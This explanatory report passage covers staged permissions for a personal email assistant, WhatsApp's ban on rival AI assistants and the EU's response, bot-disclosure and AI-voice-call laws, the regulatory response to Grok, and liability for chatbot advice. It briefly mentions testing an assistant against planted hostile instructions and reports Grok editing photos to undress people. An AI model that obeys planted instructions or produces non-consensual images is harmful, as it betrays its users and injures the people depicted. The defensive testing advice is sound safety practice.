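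Fixed limits, though, don't check the content of the actions they permit. If Nadia's assistant may write to her accountant, restricting its key won't stop it from sending the wrong figures. A better model would help with this and make fewer honest mistakes. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, even with its checker on.

### Releasing permissions in stages

OpenAI advises companies to set an "expansion gate" before they give an agent more access. The team has to write down how the agent could fail, what could influence its decisions and which actions need approval. It should also test the agent with hostile instructions and confirm that somebody can stop it. The guide sets no numerical thresholds, but Nadia could apply the idea in three stages:

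| Stage | What the assistant may do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Search her mail and summarise it for her alone | The mail service refuses when she tries to send or delete with the assistant's key, and planted instructions don't make the assistant contact an outside address |
| Drafts for approval | Write replies that she checks and sends | A few weeks of summaries match the original emails, and she notices when a friend slips a wrong recipient into a test draft |
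| Reversible actions | Label and archive mail, and hold dates in her own calendar | About 300 drafts in a row contain no serious error, and she has practised restoring mail and cancelling the key |

The test with the wrong recipient checks Nadia rather than the assistant. If she approves the misaddressed draft, her approval isn't yet a safeguard, and the address needs to be more prominent on the screen.

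The figure is 300 because if that many independent drafts contain no serious error, the true error rate is probably below 1%. At 20 drafts a day, collecting them takes about three weeks. An error rate of 1% would still mean a mistake every five days. That is tolerable for misfiled emails, which she can restore, but not for messages to clients, so the assistant shouldn't send those by itself even at the third stage. The drafts also come from ordinary mail and don't test how the assistant handles attacks, so she has to repeat the tests with planted instructions at every stage.

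Some actions are harder to undo than they seem. Nadia can restore an archived email, but she may already have missed a deadline because she didn't see the email in time. Adding guests to a calendar entry sends them invitations, so the assistant's calendar tool should not allow guests. A daily limit on archiving would also keep one bad instruction from emptying her inbox.

Her public WhatsApp agent can't follow the same stages, because clients expect an answer while she is out taking photographs. It could start by choosing from replies she has written, then compose its own once she has checked enough of its suggestions.

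Evidence from one version of an agent may not apply to the next. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to make changes. A new model may also respond differently to the same hostile email. After either kind of change, Nadia should put the assistant back on its read-only key until it passes the tests again.

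## Which rules do platforms and governments impose?

WhatsApp can remove Nadia's assistant from the app, whatever limits she sets on it. A messaging platform writes the terms that a bot's owner has to accept, may review the bot first, and can close the account without going to court. Governments add their own rules, mostly about honesty, consent and harmful content. In 2026, competition authorities also stopped Meta, which owns WhatsApp, from keeping rival AI assistants out of the app in Europe.

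### WhatsApp's ban on general-purpose assistants

Companies connect bots to WhatsApp through its business service. On 15 October 2025, Meta added a section on "AI Providers" to the service's terms. The section, which Italy's competition authority quotes (AGCM, 2025), bars developers of language models and AI assistants from offering them through the service when they are the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality". Meta decides "in its sole discretion" who counts as an AI provider and what counts as primary. The ban applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to companies already on WhatsApp.

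A business may still use AI to serve its own customers. AGCM (2025) gives the example of a restaurant taking orders with it. A furniture shop could therefore keep its bot on WhatsApp, although ChatGPT had to leave. PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* (2026) notes that a shop's bot might break the rule if it also answered general-knowledge questions. Limiting the bot to the shop's own business makes a violation less likely and gives strangers fewer ways to misuse it.

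Meta defended its ban on rival AI chatbots in WhatsApp mainly on technical grounds. Its spokesperson told Reuters (*Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots*, 2025) that chatbots strained systems that weren't designed for them. Meta also said the service existed for customer support, and that general chatbots needed a kind of help Meta wasn't ready to give. According to PPC Land, there was also a commercial reason, because the service had no price for chatbot messages and Meta earned nothing from them.

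Rivals said they had tried to solve the technical problem. OpenAI offered to share the cost of running the infrastructure, and Factoria Elcano, the Spanish maker of the assistant Luzia, asked Meta to exempt at least some types of message. According to AGCM, neither proposal succeeded.

Meta also argued that WhatsApp isn't an important way for chatbots to reach people (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*). That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure of 50 million people using ChatGPT there. Still, Meta's argument is stronger against OpenAI, which has a hugely popular app of its own, than against a small company such as Luzia. Luzia started on WhatsApp and Telegram in April 2023 and had no separate app until January 2024.

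### What the competition authorities did

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built its own assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, and it extended the case to the new terms in November 2025. AGCM worried mainly that the 37 million Italians on WhatsApp might get so used to the only assistant available that they wouldn't switch later, and that their conversations would give Meta training data no rival could match. On 24 December, AGCM announced in *A576* (2025) that it had ordered Meta to suspend the terms.

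Brazil's competition authority issued a similar order on 12 January 2026, after complaints from the chatbot companies Luzia and Zapia, according to TLT's *AI chatbots and competition law*. When the ban took full effect three days later, Meta exempted people with Italian or Brazilian phone numbers.

In March, Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), but charged for every message they sent. TuttoTech's *ChatGPT torna su WhatsApp in tutta Europa, dopo l'intervento della Commissione UE* (2026) gives the fee as €0.049 to €0.13. At that rate, a user who received 20 replies a day would cost the provider between €29 and €78 over 30 days, which few free services could afford. The company behind Poke, an assistant that works inside messaging apps, said it would accept "reasonable" charges but preferred a price per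 user (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026: *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action against Meta*).

The European Commission concluded that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban. In an announcement on 9 June, it gave Meta five working days to restore the free access that assistants had before October 2025 (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). A company that disobeys such an order can be fined up to 10% of its yearly turnover. On 8 June, Italy had closed its own case because the Commission's investigation now covered Italy too (Armellini, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*, 2026).

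This was an *interim measure*, a temporary order to prevent damage while an investigation continues. The Commission has found only "at first sight" that Meta broke competition law, and it has no deadline for a final decision. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, said the order would end by June 2029. She also said that half the complainants were American, which weakens any suspicion that the EU was simply protecting European companies.

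Meta called the order "regulatory over-reach" and said it would appeal, according to the Financial Times article *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026). The company complained that businesses as large as OpenAI would get for free a service that ordinary European businesses pay for. That objection became stronger on 1 October, when Meta resumed charging ordinary businesses for replies to customers. A furniture shop in Dublin may now pay for a message that OpenAI can send for free. Charging everyone a reasonable fee would be fairer, but someone other than Meta would probably have to decide what is reasonable.

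The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. It rejected Meta's arguments about technical pressure and whether rivals needed access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in Europe in July, but the worldwide ban remains. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) states that general-purpose assistants may operate only where the law requires Meta to allow them:

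| User's phone number | General-purpose assistants | Charge to the AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway | Allowed | None since 13 May 2026 |
| Brazil | Allowed | Per message |
| Türkiye | Allowed since 15 October 2026 | None |
| Anywhere else | Banned | Not applicable |

By Meta's dates, the company stopped charging in Europe almost four weeks before the Commission's order. But the order prevents Meta from charging again while the investigation continues.

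### Slack, Discord and Telegram

Other platforms admit AI bots more freely but restrict what developers do with the messages. Their developer terms and technical rules differ mainly in how much a bot may read:

| Platform | Access | Using messages to train AI | How users can spot a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Slack reviews apps for its marketplace, and commercial apps outside it can fetch very little message history | Banned for data obtained through Slack's developer connection | An "app" label |
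| Discord | A bot in 100 or more servers needs Discord's approval to read ordinary messages | Banned for message content unless Discord gives permission | An "app" label |
| Telegram | Anyone can register a bot, but in groups it normally receives only commands and messages meant for it | Telegram bans collecting data to build AI models | A "bot" label |

Bot labels show that a program runs the account, but not which model writes the replies or which company receives the text. They also depend on the owner registering the bot properly. Discord forbids people to automate a personal account, partly because the automated account would look like a person's.

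WhatsApp also forbids businesses to let customers' messages improve anyone else's AI, though according to PPC Land they may use the data to adapt a model solely for themselves. Businesses must also restrict messages by legal age and may not pass information from one customer's chat to another customer. A shop that puts all its customers in one session, as OpenClaw does by default, could easily break that last rule.

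### Does closing a platform protect users?

The case for closing a platform to general-purpose assistants is strongest where the platform can't see what a bot does. WhatsApp can't read encrypted messages, so it has few ways to detect a bot that gives dangerous advice or manipulates a lonely teenager. According to TuttoTech, ChatGPT on WhatsApp doesn't require an OpenAI account, so OpenAI may know little about the user beyond a phone number. Each additional company that receives messages could also leak them. Keeping general-purpose assistants out removes these risks from the platform, and Meta loses very little by doing so.

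But Meta's rule separates bots by their purpose, which is a poor guide to their danger. A shop's bot that can change delivery addresses may do more damage than a general assistant that only answers questions. Meta AI also stayed while its competitors had to leave. If the ban was meant to protect people from unreliable chatbots, Meta would need to show that its own was safer, but it didn't base its public defence on that.

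A platform could instead require every assistant, including its own, to verify its operator, check users' ages and limit what it does with their data. A rival could then gain access by meeting these conditions. The platform could still use them as an excuse to exclude competitors, particularly if it tests compliance itself, so an outside body should hear appeals.

The same dispute is more difficult on phones. In July 2026, the Commission specified how Google must open Android to rival assistants, including voice activation and the permissions to act inside other apps. Google has appealed, and Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) describes a conflict between competition and the demands of privacy and practicality. On WhatsApp, a user opens a chat with an assistant and decides what to send, but an assistant with Android permissions could read or change things in apps the user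 never mentioned. Google therefore has better grounds than Meta for demanding strict security checks. Planted notifications have already fooled Gemini, so Google should apply the same checks to its own assistant.

### Must a bot say that it is an AI?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied to AI systems that talk directly to people. The provider must design such a system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when the conversation starts. A shop that puts a bot into service under its own name may count as the provider, even if another company made the model.

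The law makes an exception if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. This probably covers a WhatsApp contact named 1-800-CHATGPT, but probably not a voice agent that murmurs "mhmm" on a restaurant's phone line. The law also makes a limited exception for systems it authorises to detect or investigate crime.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, left the August date for this notice unchanged. Article 50 also requires companies to mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text so that software can recognise them, and the Omnibus extended that deadline to 2 December for generators already on the market before August. People who publish a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial, though the duty is lighter for obviously artistic or satirical work.

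California's first bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Operators can comply by clearly stating that the account is a bot. Someone suing a shop over a bot called "Emma" would have to show that the shop meant to deceive, which is much harder than showing that it gave no notice.

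California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must make clear that it isn't one. If the operator knows the user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. The operator must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis service.

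SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service, many video-game characters and simple voice assistants. These exemptions keep the law focused on relationships, but a distressed person may confide in whatever bot they are using. If a caller tells a shop's AI phone agent that they are suicidal, the law doesn't require the agent to offer a helpline.

### Artificial voices on the phone

In the United States, the main limit on AI phone calls is a consent requirement. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, ruled that this includes voices generated by AI. A business normally needs a person's consent before making such a call, and written consent if the call is for marketing. Emergency calls and certain others are exempt. The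 call must also begin by identifying the business responsible.

The ruling doesn't require callers to disclose that a voice is artificial. The FCC proposed that requirement in August 2024, separately from the consent rule. The consent rule also doesn't cover a restaurant's agent that only answers calls, because the customer places the call.

The law allows people to claim $500 for each illegal call, and up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. At its highest capacity, GPT-Live-1 can make 10,000 three-minute calls an hour for $1,500 in model fees. If all of those calls were illegal, the caller could owe at least $5 million. That liability should deter honest businesses, but it does little to stop fraudsters abroad whom nobody can find.

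The FCC's interpretation is also less secure than it was. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that district courts don't have to follow the agency's reading of this law in private lawsuits. Courts will probably still agree with the FCC about AI voices, because the statute itself uses the word "artificial," which describes them well.

### What governments did about Grok

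After Grok's public account edited photographs to undress people, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot in January 2026. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X that month under the Online Safety Act. The European Commission opened another under the Digital Services Act, partly to find out whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features in the EU. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing and distributing the illegal images, and Virginia and Oregon sued in November.

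These authorities used laws written mostly for platforms and for illegal pictures. The EU then added a rule about the tools themselves. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, part of the Digital Omnibus, covers people who use a system for this purpose and companies that sell a general image generator without reasonable safeguards against it, even if they advertise it for something else.

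How much the ban achieves will depend on what counts as reasonable. A photograph doesn't show whether the person agreed, so a cautious provider may refuse all requests to undress real people. That would also block performers who wanted such pictures of themselves, which seems a small loss compared with the harm to people who didn't agree. Companies that breach the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

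The United States has focused on removing images after they are posted. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to delete intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Grok was posting about 340 images a minute in early January, and at that rate it could have published nearly a million more in 48 hours. Removal is still necessary because people will keep making such images with tools that no regulator controls.

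### Who is responsible for one harmful message?

Suppose a furniture shop's WhatsApp bot tells a customer that a tall bookcase doesn't need to be attached to the wall, and the bookcase falls and breaks a child's arm.

The shop is the most obvious party to sue, since it chose the bot and used it to advise customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot. The bot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although another page on the site said otherwise. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is persuasive, because a customer has no reason to trust one part of a company's website less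 than another.

The model's provider is harder to hold responsible. OpenAI's policies hold businesses responsible for how they and their customers use its models, and Anthropic's usage policy requires businesses to tell consumers when they are talking to an AI. If the shop ignored such rules, the provider could cut it off and might have a claim against it. But the injured child never signed the shop's contract with the provider, so that contract doesn't settle what the provider owes the child.

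Courts have only begun to decide when AI companies are liable for what their chatbots say. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a judge in Georgia dismissed a radio host's defamation claim over a false answer from ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had warned about errors and the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could proceed with claims over her son's suicide, including a claim that the chatbot was a defective product. The case later settled, so no court decided whether the company was liable.

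The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that a defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The child's family might have a claim against whoever made the bot and perhaps against the maker of the model inside it. They would still have to persuade a court that one bad answer made the software defective. The directive wouldn't have helped Moffatt, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

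WhatsApp is the least likely of the three to pay. It couldn't read the message, and European law generally protects a company that merely carries or stores other people's content without knowing it is illegal. WhatsApp's terms also make a business "solely and fully liable" for the AI companies it hires, according to PPC Land. On X, by contrast, the same corporate group made Grok, ran its account and owned the platform, so it had no outside business to blame.

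### Records that the law requires

The shop will need a record of what its bot said, but the AI Act probably doesn't require one. The Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must record events automatically, and the provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most such uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys.

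Telemarketers have stricter duties in the United States, where a federal rule requires them to keep many records of their calls for five years. European privacy law, by contrast, lets a business keep personal data only as long as necessary. The shop can reconcile the two by setting a fixed period that covers likely complaints, then deleting anything that isn't part of a dispute.

Moffatt could prove what Air Canada's chatbot had told him because he had taken a screenshot. A customer who gets the same advice from a voice agent may have to rely on the business's own log unless they recorded the call.
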